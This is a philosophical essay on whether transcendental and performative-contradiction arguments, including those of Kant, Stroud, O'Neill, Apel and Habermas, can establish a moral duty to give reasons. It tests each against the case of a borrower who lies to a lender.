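This is a kind of indirect proof, which Kant banned from philosophy of this sort. It also has a more basic fault. Let r be "someone is asserting something". The opposite, "no one is asserting anything", defeats itself whenever anyone asserts it, so the first two lines hold, and so does the third. But before there were any speakers, r was false. The mistake is in the step from the third line to the fourth. To get r from "r or not-r", one has to show that not-r is false, but the second line establishes only that nobody can consistently assert not-r.

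An advocate could answer that nobody was there to give the argument at the time, and that whenever somebody does give it, somebody is asserting something. This is correct, but it makes the example a special case, because here asserting not-r makes r true. So r follows from the act alone, and the third line is unnecessary. In the general form, the act only has to commit the speaker to r, and a person can be committed to something false. Even the special case guarantees r only while someone is talking. A duty established this way would bind the borrower only while he was denying it, which would be of little use to the lender.

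### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud raised this difficulty in 1968 against transcendental arguments in general. Someone making such an argument starts from something a sceptic can be expected to accept, usually a fact about our own minds, and claims that it would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's leading example, Kant argues that we could not be aware of our thoughts and sensations as coming one after another unless we were aware of something lasting outside us, and he infers that there must be an external world.

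Stroud replied that whatever such an argument identifies as necessary, the sceptic can say it is enough that we believe it, or that it appears to be so. *Transcendental Arguments* (Stern 2007) quotes a later version of the point, in which Stroud allows that one way of thinking may require another. But to get from how we think to how the world is, we would have to find and cross "a bridge of necessity", and he sees no explanation of how anyone could. An idealist can close the gap by holding that the world depends on our thought, and a verificationist by holding that nobody can have a belief without being in a position to determine whether it is true. But either doctrine would answer the sceptic by itself, making the transcendental argument redundant.

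The objection also applies to the duty to give reasons. A court that relies on oaths may need its witnesses to believe that God punishes perjury, but the oaths will work just as well if he does not. Similarly, people may be unable to argue with one another unless they believe they owe each other reasons. This would explain why the belief is widespread without showing that it is true.

### Modest arguments and higher stakes

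Stern thinks Stroud's objection is weaker than its reputation suggests. Stroud never explains why it should be easier to know what one belief requires of another than to know what our thought requires of the world. Both are claims about necessity, and introspection cannot settle either. Stern recommends modesty for a different reason. The sceptic distrusts his senses because they can mislead him, but his judgements about what is necessary can mislead him too, so he has no reason to trust the premise of a transcendental argument more than his senses. If his opponents reply that the mere possibility of error is no reason for doubt, then it was no reason to doubt the senses either, and ordinary perception would have been a sufficient answer to him.

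Something similar holds in ethics. The argument against the denial depends on the claim that nobody can assert anything without accepting a duty to give reasons, and philosophers of language disagree about that claim. Hardly anyone doubts that the borrower wronged the lender, so if the lender may rely on judgements that could be mistaken, he would do better to start from that one. The borrower will reject that judgement, but he can also reject the claim about assertion.

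A modest transcendental argument aims only to show how things must appear to us or what we must believe. Stroud came to favour this approach. In one of his examples, described by Bardon, we can identify someone's belief that a lemon is yellow only because we take some things to be yellow. So we could not consistently attribute beliefs about colour to people and conclude that all those beliefs are false. Stroud calls such beliefs invulnerable, though he admits that they may be untrue. He suggests that beliefs about value are similar, partly because we cannot make sense of people as acting without attributing values to them. This is little help to the lender, since the borrower already has values if he values money.

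Christopher Hookway thinks the benefit of a modest argument is that people who already hold a belief need not take a doubt about it seriously if nobody can consistently raise that doubt. Stern has asked whether it is really a virtue for a belief to be immune from doubt when it may still be false. Bardon finds it something of a sleight of hand to announce a discovery about how we think and then treat the question of how things are as settled.

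Bardon's alternative is what he calls a performative transcendental argument, in which the sceptic's own act of affirming his doubt is evidence against it. The clearest case is Hintikka's reading of Descartes. Stroud's objection doesn't apply to it, because anyone who seems to himself to be thinking is thinking. Other cases depend on theories that the sceptic might reject. Hilary Putnam argued that people who had always been brains in vats could not refer to brains and vats, so anyone who can wonder whether we are in this situation is not in it. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Putnam's theory of reference. Bardon thinks the argument still has value because it "raises the stakes". The sceptic can keep his doubt only by giving up some other commitment, and the strength of the argument depends on how attached he is to that commitment.

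In the strongest performative contradictions, asserting a claim makes it false. The lender can't use one here, because asserting that no one need justify their actions doesn't make that claim false. He can still give the borrower more to lose, but only by threatening the borrower's credit, which the borrower has already risked for a loan. An argument that works only on people who care enough about what they would lose resembles a hypothetical imperative, and the lender hoped to establish a categorical one.

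### Which reply suits a moral principle

Kettner offers a bolder reply, which applies to norms and not to facts about the external world. Even if we cannot help believing in lasting objects outside us, there may be none, because such objects would exist independently of us. But Kettner thinks the validity of a norm is only something that people construct together by giving and assessing reasons. He therefore argues that if nobody can doubt a norm without taking part in argument, and nobody can take part in argument without acknowledging the norm, there is no difference between its being valid for us and its being valid. He limits this to the necessary presuppositions of discourse, so a community can still be wrong about anything else it agrees on.

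This has some plausibility, since if everyone who could question a norm had to accept it anyway, it is hard to say what the norm would have to match in order to be correct. Many moral realists would still disagree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that, for them, reason may require us to make judgements that happen to be false. Mackie is also awkward to cite here, since he later argued that people who make ordinary moral judgements claim an objective authority that nothing has. He could grant that people cannot avoid making such claims and still consider them all mistaken. Kettner's account of validity may be right, but the borrower did not accept it by asserting the denial. The lender would have to defend it separately, and the argument would then no longer rest only on what the borrower has supplied.

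Kettner's reply also supports a duty only where people cannot avoid accepting it. A witness may be unable to testify without accepting that she must answer counsel's questions, but she need not answer them if he stops her in the street. Similarly, if people have to acknowledge a duty to give reasons while they argue, Kettner's account shows only that the duty is valid for people who are arguing. The borrower was asking for money when he lied, not trying to settle a disputed claim.

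The modest reply therefore suits a moral principle better, because the borrower can accept it without accepting a theory of validity or a claim about people who are not arguing. If he accepts the norm of assertion, the lender can tell him that he may not both offer the denial as his defence and refuse to back it up. This takes away an excuse but gives him no new reason to be honest, so the reply is most useful to people who already think they have such a reason and worry that the denial might undermine it.

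## Why Kant rejected proof by refuting the opposite

Even if an argument did refute the claim that no one need justify their actions, Kant would have objected to using it to prove a principle. Near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he sets out three rules for transcendental proofs, his term for proofs that try to establish a substantive claim without relying on observation. The third rule is that such a proof must be direct, meaning that it may not establish a claim by refuting the opposite claim (A789–794/B817–822, where A and B stand for the first and second editions).

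### What an indirect proof leaves out

According to Kant, a direct proof convinces people that a claim is true and also shows them what makes it true. An indirect proof can make them certain without showing them why the claim is true. Suppose a woman finds water in her cellar. If it had come in from outside, the ground around the house would be wet, but the ground is dry. She can be certain that the water is coming from inside the house, but she doesn't yet know which pipe is leaking.

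Kant understood that people like indirect proofs because a contradiction is usually easier to see than a long chain of grounds. A claim is also easier to refute than to confirm by its consequences, since one false consequence is enough to refute it, whereas nobody could check every consequence to confirm it. Kant still considered indirect proof a last resort, for cases where the grounds are too numerous or too well hidden for a direct proof. Loparić (1991), in *Kant on Indirect Proofs*, takes Kant's main reason for the rule against indirect proof to be that it gives no insight into why a claim is true.

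If the lender refutes the claim that no one need justify their actions, he knows that some action needs justifying but, like the woman with the wet cellar, he doesn't know why. So he can't tell whether lying for money needs justifying, who is entitled to hear the reasons, or what would count as a good reason. He needs to know all of this to derive the categorical imperative from a duty to give reasons.

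### Two ways a refutation can mislead

Kant allows indirect proofs in mathematics, where he thinks nobody can mistake a feature of our thinking for a feature of the thing we are thinking about. A geometer can construct a triangle and soon discover any unfounded assumption about it. Natural scientists can guard against the mistake by comparing observations. Philosophers who argue from concepts alone have neither safeguard, and Kant describes two ways a refutation can mislead them.

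A claim may conflict only with the conditions under which we can think. Kant's example is a being that exists with unconditional necessity. He says we cannot conceive of such a being and may fairly oppose every theoretical proof that it exists, but we have no right to call it impossible, because our failure to conceive of it is a fact about us. The argument against the claim that no one need justify their actions is open to the same objection, since that claim may be true even if nobody can seriously maintain it. Barry Stroud raised this objection against transcendental arguments nearly two centuries after Kant.

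Refuting a claim also fails to prove its opposite when both are false because they share a false presupposition. Philosophers had tried to prove that the world is finite in space by refuting the claim that it is infinite, and vice versa. Kant thought both sides wrongly assumed that the world we perceive exists as a completed whole. In his view, we can always explore further, but there is no completed whole that could be finite or infinite.

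Either people have a duty to justify their actions or they don't, so this objection seems not to apply if the denial means only that they have no such duty. But someone who says that no one need justify their actions often means something stronger, that people are *entitled* to act without justification. An entitlement, like a duty, presupposes rules that cover the case. When a small child pushes a bishop across the carpet, the rules of chess neither permit nor forbid it. If no rules of duty and entitlement covered human conduct, the borrower would have no duty to justify his lie and no entitlement to leave it unjustified. So the lender could refute the entitlement without establishing the duty.

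Both men also presuppose that people can act for reasons. No one asks whether a river has to justify flooding a field, because a river can't act for reasons. If human actions were like floods, excusing the borrower from giving reasons would be as pointless as demanding them. Kant thought a defence of morality had to address this presupposition, and he did so by discussing freedom.

Kant's rule against indirect proof is less strict than it sounds. Lau, in *The Problem of Method in Transcendental Philosophy*, points out that Kant himself uses indirect proofs in the *Critique*, including in his refutation of idealism, and concludes that the rules are maxims against careless reasoning rather than a ban based on logic. On this reading, one may argue indirectly against the claim that no one need justify their actions if one first shows that the contradiction lies in the claim itself and not merely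 in the position of the person asserting it. Showing this is the main task, and pointing to a performative contradiction does not accomplish it.

Kant compares the indirect method to a champion who defends his party's honour by offering to fight anyone who questions it. The fight shows only who is stronger, not who is right. Spectators who see each side win in turn may come to doubt that there is any truth to find. Kant thinks they should instead tell the champions to stop and require each side to prove its own case.

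### Who has to prove what

Earlier in the same chapter, Kant seems much more lenient toward someone who cannot prove his case. He is discussing claims that go beyond all possible experience, such as that the soul is immortal. Theoretical argument can't settle them either way. But in practical matters, he says, reason has "rights of possession" that it need not and could not prove, and the burden of proof falls on the opponent (A776–777/B804–805). He quotes a Latin legal maxim that the possessor is in the better position.

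Someone in possession of a claim may defend it with hypotheses that he could never establish. Suppose an opponent argues that the soul cannot outlive the body, because physical illness disturbs the mind. The defender may reply that the body is perhaps only a condition of thinking in this life. Kant doesn't assert this, and he expects the defender to drop the suggestion once the opponent stops claiming to know better. Chance (2015), in *Kant and the Discipline of Reason*, takes the passage to be about defending claims held on practical grounds against critics who say they have refuted them.

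On Kant's view, the lender could use the argument from self-defeat to defend his claim that people owe each other reasons, but not to prove it. He could ask the borrower to prove that people don't owe each other reasons, and the argument would show that the borrower is in no position to insist on his denial. But Kant allows such arguments only for "defending a right, not in order to establish it". He also warns that treating objections to a claim as proof of its opposite is just as presumptuous as asserting the claim.

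The borrower might also say that he is the one in possession, so the lender bears the burden of proof. People who say that someone is under an obligation normally have to prove it, as a creditor has to prove a debt. Kant would answer that possession belongs to whoever asserts something as a practically necessary supposition. The lender would then have to show that the duty to give reasons is practically necessary, and he cannot show this by appealing to a rule about the burden of proof.

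### Whether the rule applies to morality

Kant states his ban for "the transcendental enterprises of pure reason", in a chapter about speculation, the attempt to find out how things are. Chance argues that the whole chapter is meant to stop people from making judgements about objects beyond the reach of the senses. Kant ends the section on proofs by sending reason back to "its proper territory", which he says is that of practical principles. The categorical imperative is one of these principles. It tells people how to act and does not describe an object beyond the senses, so the ban as worded probably does not cover it.

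Kant's rules for proofs concern synthetic a priori propositions, and he calls the categorical imperative one (4:440). He also thinks that it can bind us only if we are free, and no one can observe freedom. Refuting the opposite of a claim doesn't show why the claim is true, which is as much a drawback in ethics as anywhere else. Opponents in ethics can also share a false presupposition, in which case refuting one doesn't prove the other right.

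Kant's warning about the conditions of our thinking is harder to apply. We cannot establish how big the world is from what we are able to think, but a person has to answer the question of what to do from his own position as the one deciding. If he cannot decide anything without supposing something, he has to suppose it for the purpose of deciding, whether or not it is true. This would not directly help the lender, because the borrower can make decisions without asserting anything, but it helps explain how Kant could mistrust such arguments in metaphysics and still rely on a similar one in ethics.

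### Freedom in the *Groundwork*

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant attempts to justify the categorical imperative without starting from an opponent's mistake. He argues from what a will is:

1. A will is a rational being's power to bring things about. It is free if it can do so without outside causes determining what it does.
2. Every cause works according to some law. A free will cannot get its law from outside, so it must be a law to itself. Kant calls this autonomy.
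3. A will that is a law to itself acts only on maxims that can also be universal laws. This is the categorical imperative, so "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447).
4. A being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is, for practical purposes, really free (4:448). Every rational being with a will is like this.

Kant supports the last step by considering what making a judgement involves. Someone adding up a bill must regard the total as his own conclusion, and he could not do so if he thought, as he wrote it down, that a drug was making him write that number. Kant argues that a rational being must likewise regard its decisions as its own.

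Kant does not say that this proves we are free. He explains in a footnote that he can leave that theoretical question open, because the laws that bind a free being would also bind a being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom. O'Neill (1989) observes in *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III* that this idea might still be an illusion we can't escape. She also stresses that the first three steps are conditional, since they establish only what follows *if* a rational being is free.

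O'Neill finds Kant's reasoning in the third step compressed and sketchy, and asks why he counts desires, but not reason, as outside influences. She answers that desires vary from person to person and depend on natural causes. A will independent of all such things could be guided only by principles that hold for all rational agents. Her answer does more to explain what Kant means by autonomy than to show that anyone has it.

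Kant then imagines someone asking the borrower's question, why the universal validity of a maxim should limit what we do, and admits that so far "we can give no satisfactory answer". He suspects "a kind of circle" (4:450), in which we assume that we are free in order to think of ourselves as subject to moral laws, and then say that we are subject to them because we are free.

Kant escapes the circle by distinguishing two standpoints. When a person views his actions as events, he sees them as part of nature, with causes like any other events. When he reasons, he is aware of an activity that doesn't simply come to him through the senses, and he regards himself as belonging to what Kant calls the world of understanding. This gives him a reason to think himself free that does not presuppose morality. Kant adds that the world of understanding is the basis of the world of the senses, and that the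 law of the world of understanding therefore appears as an "ought" to anyone who belongs to both.

The argument is direct in the sense Kant required, since it traces the obligation to freedom as its source. But the borrower would have to accept much of Kant's metaphysics before the argument moved him. Kant tries to bring the point closer to ordinary life by claiming that even the worst scoundrel, when he hears of examples of honesty and kindness, wishes he were honest and kind too, but the borrower may only wish that people thought he was.

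Kant also admits that he can't explain how freedom is possible. He says that to explain something is to trace it back to laws whose objects we could experience, and freedom is not such an object. Where explanation stops, there is "nothing left over except defense" (4:459). He defends freedom against people who say that it contradicts the laws of nature by replying that they consider human beings from only one of the two standpoints. The first *Critique* allows this use of refutation, which removes an objection and proves nothing further. At the end of the book he says that we cannot comprehend the necessity of the moral law, though we can comprehend why we can't (4:463).

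### The fact of reason

Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant still holds that freedom and the moral law imply each other, but he now argues that we know the law first. We become conscious of it as soon as we form maxims, and we learn from it that we are free. He says we cannot know freedom first, because we are not directly conscious of it and experience shows us only natural causes.

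Kant illustrates this with a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust. If a gallows stood outside the house to hang him as soon as he had satisfied it, he would find that he could resist. If his prince instead threatened him with the same gallows unless he gave false evidence against an honest man, he might not dare to say that he would refuse, but he would have to admit that he could. He judges that he can refuse because he is conscious that he ought to.

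Kant calls this consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" (5:31). He means that we can't infer it from anything we knew beforehand, such as that we are free, and that it doesn't come from the senses. He then says that no deduction can prove the "objective reality" of the moral law, which is nevertheless "firmly established of itself" (5:47). In the first *Critique* he could justify principles such as causality by showing that experience would be impossible without them. He cannot do the same for the moral law, because it is supposed to guide us in bringing things about, not describe objects that we come to know in some other way. Instead of a proof, he offers as a credential that the moral law gives definite content to the idea of freedom, which theoretical philosophy had to leave room for but could not make definite.

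Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'*, argues that this is not circular, even though Kant derives freedom from the moral law and the law's validity from freedom. On her reading, Kant starts only from our *consciousness* of being under an obligation, which might be an illusion. This consciousness reveals our freedom, and because a free will is subject to the moral law, the law binds us. Kleingeld is right that the premise differs from the conclusion, but anyone who suspects that the obligation is an illusion may well suspect the same of our freedom. She does not claim to have fully vindicated the argument.

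Kleingeld reports harsher responses from Paul Guyer, who compares the appeal to a fact of reason to "footstamping", and Allen Wood, who calls it "moralistic bluster". Some of her colleagues have tried to defend Kant by pointing out that his word *Factum* could also mean a deed, in which case he would be referring to something reason does, not a fact he expects us to accept. She finds this reading attractive, although it fits some passages better than others.

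Kant thought the fact was undeniable, and that we need only look at how people judge their own conduct. He says a man who has lost at cards may be annoyed with himself, but if he has won by cheating, he must despise himself when he thinks of the moral law. The borrower could reply that he has tried this and feels fine. Kant can hardly appeal to remorse, since he says elsewhere in the book that a man must be "at least half honest" even to form an idea of such feelings. He would have to maintain that the borrower is conscious of the law anyway, but the borrower has admitted only that his maxim fails a test.

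### Whether Kant changed his mind

Most commentators think Kant gave up the argument of the *Groundwork*. There he had apparently tried to derive morality from freedom, which a person might grant without having any moral views. In the second *Critique* he starts instead from our awareness of morality, which he calls the fact of reason. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, traces this interpretation to a 1960 essay by Dieter Henrich, who thought the change was an improvement. Schoenecker, in *Why There Is No Fact of Reason in the Groundwork*, also holds that the fact of reason replaces the earlier deduction, as a new theory of how we know that the moral law binds us.

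Beyleveld thinks that Kant never abandoned the justification he gave in the *Groundwork*. In the second *Critique*, Kant says that the book presupposes the *Groundwork*, which had provided and justified a formula of the moral law (5:8). He would have to be forgetful or disingenuous to say this if he had just abandoned that justification. Beyleveld also notes that Kant rules out a deduction "by any efforts of theoretical reason", so a practical argument may remain possible. On Beyleveld's reading, both books argue that an agent who rejects the moral law misunderstands what it is to be an agent. Beyleveld takes this way of arguing from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth.

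Beyleveld counts Kleingeld as an ally on whether Kant retreated. O'Neill is also an ally, but she thinks the fact of reason was never meant to justify the moral law and only describes how that law figures in ordinary people's lives. Kleingeld objects that Kant introduces the fact of reason immediately before concluding that pure reason can guide action, so it is unlikely to be an afterthought.

The evidence for a change seems stronger. Kant calls the deduction of the moral principle "vainly sought" and says that the law needs no justification, and it is hard to read either remark as applying only to theoretical arguments. He also says outright that our knowledge cannot begin from freedom. Beyleveld replies that the order doesn't matter, because freedom and the moral law imply each other. That may be true for someone who already accepts one of them. But the order matters a great deal to the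 borrower, who might grant that he is free yet has no reason to grant that the moral law binds him.

If Beyleveld is right, though, Kant's own argument comes close to the kind he warned against, because it depends on what an agent cannot deny without misunderstanding herself. Beyleveld avoids the mistake by limiting the conclusion to what an agent must accept to understand herself. He says the argument does not establish a freestanding truth about agents. The lender would have to settle for a similarly limited conclusion.

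### O'Neill's vindication of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason* describes O'Neill's interpretation as the most prominent contemporary one. Before asking whether reason supports morality, O'Neill asks why anyone should follow reason at all. One can't prove the authority of reason from something more basic, because the proof would have to use reasoning. She thinks Kant saw this and did not try to give reason a foundation.

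Kant started instead with people who find that they can reason but keep running into contradictions. They need some discipline in their thinking. If they got it from a church, a government, an expert or their own preferences, they would be relying on an authority they had not examined. Suppose some villagers are deciding where to dig a well, and one says his grandmother pointed out the spot in a dream. Those who revere his grandmother may be satisfied, but he has given the others no reason they can follow. In *Constructing Authorities*, O'Neill holds that we can build the authority of reason by offering only reasons that others, including people who disagree with us, can follow.

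The only discipline left, then, is one that people impose on themselves, using principles that do not fail when everyone uses them and when people apply them to their own reasoning. O'Neill finds this idea in Kant's remark that reason has "no dictatorial authority" and that its verdict is the agreement of free citizens, each of whom may object or even veto (A738/B766). A requirement to think and act only on principles that everyone could follow is very close to the categorical imperative. O'Neill therefore proposes that the categorical imperative is the supreme principle of all reasoning, not just moral reasoning.

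This answers the regress of reasons better than another premise would. Anyone who asks for a further reason wants one he can follow, so he already relies on the standard O'Neill describes. The reply also fits Kant's statement that nothing is so useful or so sacred that it is exempt from criticism, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that no one need justify their actions. But Kant is describing what reason must submit to if it is to have any authority. It does not follow that each person must justify each action to anyone who asks. The borrower could agree that any reason he offers must be one the lender can follow, and still decline to offer one.

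If the borrower does give his reason, the lender can "follow" it in the sense of understanding that he wanted money and lied to get it. But the lender could not follow it in the stronger sense of adopting the same principle together with everyone else, because then nobody would lend. O'Neill needs this stronger sense to arrive at the categorical imperative. Ordinary argument seems to need only the weaker one, and people understand each other's reasons every day without being able to share them.

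## Arguments from what arguing presupposes

The borrower may refuse to give the lender a reason for his lie, but so far he has been willing to argue. He has asserted that no one need justify their actions, answered objections to this claim and pointed out mistakes in the lender's reasoning. Karl-Otto Apel thought this committed him to a moral norm much like the categorical imperative, because anyone who argues seriously has already accepted such a norm, whatever they are arguing for.

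### Apel's argument

Apel presents the argument in an essay translated in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). In outline, it runs as follows.

1. A doubt about morality needs an answer only if someone raises it seriously, as a question that has a right answer. To do that is to enter into discourse.
2. Discourse settles questions by reasons alone, so the participants must treat everyone who could take part as having equal rights to make claims and challenge them.
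3. So the doubter has already accepted a norm of equal recognition.
4. This norm is a moral one, and it holds outside discourse too.

The first step seems to leave out people who keep their doubts to themselves. Apel answers that thinking is a kind of discussion. López de Lizaga (2010) explains in *Kant y Apel* that Apel relies here on Wittgenstein's argument against private languages. A speaker whom nobody could correct could not be sure that he was using a word properly, so even solitary thought depends on a community of speakers. If the borrower lies awake wondering whether he owes the lender an explanation, he is weighing reasons that other people could assess.

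A person can, however, depend on a community for language without treating its members as equals. A snob, for example, may despise the nurse who taught him to talk. The second step therefore needs its own support, which Kettner provides by imagining discourse without the norm. If participants could take an objection less seriously merely because of who raised it, they could make any conflict of reasons disappear by discounting the person responsible for it. They could then no longer think of themselves as finding out which reasons were better. Kettner allows experts to exclude laypeople from a specialist discussion, but only for reasons that the laypeople could accept.

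Apel's own example is a speaker who asserts as true that he need not recognize all possible participants as having equal rights. By asserting this, he invites everyone to agree, including the people whose right to object he denies.

This is partly convincing. If the borrower dismissed an objection because it came from a moneylender, he would have stopped trying to find out who was right. But the equality involved is only equality among reasoners. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy about how to double the area of a square and treats his answers as he would anyone's. Nobody present thinks that the boy should therefore go free. Socrates may have been wrong to treat him as an equal only in argument, but he did not break any rule of argument.

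Apel drew a much stronger conclusion from the norm, that people who argue must concern themselves with all human needs, so far as argument can reconcile each person's needs with everyone else's. Kettner's *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* points out that Apel reached this principle by also assuming that one should not unnecessarily sacrifice any individual's interest. That assumption is already moral, and the borrower did not accept it by starting to argue.

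Apel does have a good reason for starting from argument rather than self-interest. Some philosophers, following Hobbes, try to justify norms as bargains from which everyone gains. Apel objects that rival mafia gangs can also strike bargains, agreeing on rules that let them all sell drugs undisturbed at the expense of people who were not consulted. And someone who accepts the law only because he profits from it will privately reserve the right to break it whenever he safely can, as the borrower does.

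### How Apel hopes to escape the regress

Apel calls his argument an ultimate justification (*Letztbegründung*), meaning one that needs no further support. Hans Albert had argued that all attempts at such a justification end in a regress, a circle or an arbitrary halt. Apel agrees that they do if justifying a principle means deriving it from something else. But he denies that it has to mean that, and he thinks Albert is being dogmatic in assuming it does.

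Apel proposes that a principle has an ultimate justification if nobody can argue against it without a performative contradiction and nobody can deduce it without begging the question. The second condition counts the circularity that Albert complains about in the principle's favour. A circular proof normally fails, but Apel says this circle arises because anyone who argues, even against the principle, already presupposes it. Stopping at such a principle would not be arbitrary, since nobody could argue for stopping anywhere else.

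Wolfgang Kuhlmann, who defends Apel's approach, thinks it also improves on Kant's transcendental arguments. His reason, as López de Lizaga reports it, is that a sceptic such as Hume can reject Kant's starting points, for instance by saying that he can't tell objective events from imagined ones, but can hardly deny that he is arguing.

Albert held that we should treat every statement, including Apel's, as a fallible hypothesis. He recommended this as a moral decision rather than trying to prove it, which by his own account he could not do. Velasco (2020), in *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso*, describes how Apel applied the principle to itself. If the statement that all statements are fallible is itself fallible, then some statements may be infallible. If it is infallible, it is false. Apel concluded that Albert would have to exempt his own principle from criticism.

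The first half of this dilemma doesn't undermine Albert's position. A proofreader can believe that every book contains a misprint and admit that she may be wrong. She concedes that there might be a book without one, but she doesn't contradict herself, because she can believe something while admitting that it could turn out to be false. Albert can hold his fallibilism in the same way.

He can also ask how Apel knows what arguing presupposes. As Velasco notes, the test doesn't produce principles by itself. Someone has to suggest a candidate, imagine a sceptic denying it and see whether a contradiction results, and they may overlook something at each point. Velasco accepts that the results are fallible in this sense, but she thinks that only a logical objection could overturn them, not a discovery about how people in fact argue. She is probably right, but Apel can still claim certainty only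 for what arguing really presupposes, not for anyone's list of its presuppositions. It is hard to see how we could be mistaken about the principle of non-contradiction, but easy to see how we could be mistaken about equal rights for all possible participants, because "equal rights" may cover a right to be heard or a right not to be enslaved.

### Whether Apel confuses "must" with "ought"

When Apel first stated his norm in 1973, he wrote that all beings capable of communicating in language *müssen* be recognized as persons. German uses *müssen* for what a person cannot help doing and *sollen* for what a person ought to do, and López de Lizaga takes Apel's choice of word to reveal a confusion. Moral norms apply to a free will, and a person can break them. It would be pointless to demand that people obey a norm they could not break. Apel's norm, however, is supposed to be inescapable for anyone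 who argues. If people can't break it, it isn't moral, and if they can, López de Lizaga sees no sense in which all argument presupposes it.

He finds support in Kant, who thought that the moral law would be valid even if no one had ever obeyed it. In unpublished notes, Kant once tried to base moral demands on the free activity of reason, but he gave up, apparently because the freedom we have in thinking is not the freedom we need to be responsible for our actions.

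Apel has an answer to López de Lizaga's dilemma, because accepting a norm is different from obeying it. A driver who checks for police before running a red light shows that he accepts that the traffic laws apply to him, even though he then breaks one. Similarly, people who argue may be unable to avoid accepting that others have a right to object, but they can still shout them down. So accepting the norm could be inescapable even though people can break it.

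But this answer also limits what Apel has shown. Even if he is right that the borrower cannot help accepting the norm while arguing, Stroud's objection still applies, because people may have no duty to obey a norm they cannot help accepting.

### Habermas's two principles

Habermas shared Apel's starting point but drew a more cautious conclusion. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he imagines a community that has lost its religion, and with it any common idea of how to live. Its members still have moral disputes, which they want to settle by talking rather than by force or bargaining. All they have left in common is the practice of deliberating. Habermas asks whether that practice contains enough to justify moral norms.

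Habermas proposes two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), people can claim that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in practical discourse, that is, in discourse about what to do. By acceptance he means being convinced by reasons, not agreeing to terms because they suit one. (D) does not specify how anyone could justify a norm to everyone, so Habermas adds the universalization principle, (U). Under (U), a norm is valid if everyone concerned could accept together, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and values.

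A norm might allow people who are short of money to make promises they don't intend to keep. If people generally observed it, lenders would lose their money or stop lending. Neither lenders nor borrowers who need loans could accept this, so the norm fails. Kant would also have rejected it, but he asks the borrower to apply the test in his own head. Habermas thinks that people in a society with many ways of life cannot reliably imagine what a rule would mean to someone else, so the lender has to speak for himself.

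Habermas hopes to derive (U) from the rules of argument. He originally took these from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. According to Alexy's rules, everyone able to speak and act may take part in discourse; they may question any claim, introduce any claim and express their attitudes, wishes and needs; and nobody may use coercion to stop them. By 1998 Habermas had reduced the list to four presuppositions:

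- No one who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
- The participants must mean what they say.
- There must be no coercion, so that only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

Unlike Apel, Habermas denies that these presuppositions are moral norms. The first opens a discussion to everyone but does not imply that any rule of conduct binds everyone. The duty to be truthful likewise binds people only as participants in an argument, just as a duty to show one's working binds people only as candidates in a mathematics exam. Habermas insists on this because deriving morality from the presuppositions would be circular if they were already moral. He holds that moral obligation enters with the norms people bring to a discussion from ordinary life, and that the rules of argument only help to select among these norms.

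### Whether (U) follows

According to Habermas, the first two presuppositions guarantee that only reasons giving equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome, and the other two guarantee that nothing except reasons can. The second claim is sound, since it more or less repeats what the presuppositions say, but the first is not.

Suppose some villagers are dividing up their common pasture. A descendant of the founders argues that the founding families should graze more sheep than the newcomers because their ancestors cleared the land. He lets everyone speak, listens to what they say, means what he says himself, and threatens nobody. His reason may be bad, but offering it breaks none of the four rules. Giving everyone an equal chance to speak about how much each person's interests should count does not guarantee that those interests will count equally.

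Habermas can point out that his derivation also relies on an idea of what it means to justify a norm, expressed in (D). The proposal fails (D) because the newcomers would not accept it. But Habermas has ruled out refusals that rest on what each party stands to gain. If the founder's descendant has a good reason, the newcomers should find it convincing, and if the reason is bad, something other than (D) must make it so. Habermas describes his concept of justification as weak enough not to prejudge the result. The descendant would accept a concept such as "showing by good reasons that people should follow the norm", but this does not yield (U). He disputes concepts that would yield it, such as "showing that the norm is equally in everyone's interest".

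Velasco reaches a similar result by another route. The argument can start from theoretical discourse, which is about what is true, or from moral discourse, which is about which norms are justified. A moral sceptic takes part in theoretical discourse, and this may well presuppose that the participants recognize one another as equals, but nothing follows about how they should behave elsewhere. Something like (U) may follow from moral discourse, but a person who doubts that norms can be justified does not take part in it, because he is still discussing the theoretical question of whether it has any point. On this view Habermas's argument works only for people who have grown up with obligations and already know what it is to have one.

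Habermas largely accepts this limit. He says the structure of communication is not enough to show that a community should abandon its own values in favour of treating everyone equally. He also thinks (U) needs support from a historical account of how modern societies developed. His first step toward (U) was a conjecture "arrived at abductively", meaning that he proposed it because it would make sense of the moral judgements people already make. This is a respectable way to support a principle, but the lender cannot use it on someone who makes no such judgements.

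Albrecht Wellmer, another philosopher in the Frankfurt tradition, doubted that (U) was a moral principle. In a passage that Velasco quotes, he complains that it mixes up morality with democratic legitimacy and fails to convince as an account of either. (U) seems most plausible as a test for legislation. A parliament considering a new tax should ask what would happen if everyone paid it, and whether those affected could accept the results. But people usually don't need such a forecast to know that they shouldn't cheat a friend. Habermas later separated morality from democratic legitimacy. He kept (D) as a general principle, which takes the form of (U) in morality and of a principle of democracy in law.

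### Rules for arguing and rules for acting

The main objection to both Apel and Habermas is that even if the rules of argument did require equal respect for everyone, they might require it only of people who were arguing. In Wellmer's version, duties of rationality concern arguments, whoever makes them, while moral duties concern people, however bad their arguments are. The lender is entitled to his money even if he reasons poorly, and we have many moral duties to babies, who can't argue at all.

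The rules of argument may also stop binding the borrower once the argument ends. Habermas himself raised this objection to Apel. In a passage that López de Lizaga quotes, Habermas says that participants who had to respect one another as equals in an argument could free themselves from that constraint as soon as they left it.

The rules also do not require an argument to take place. A rule that the chair of a meeting must let everyone speak does not oblige anyone to call a meeting. The borrower and the lender began to argue only after the lie, and they argued about the denial. The borrower can let the lender object as often as he likes, answer every objection sincerely, and still keep the money.

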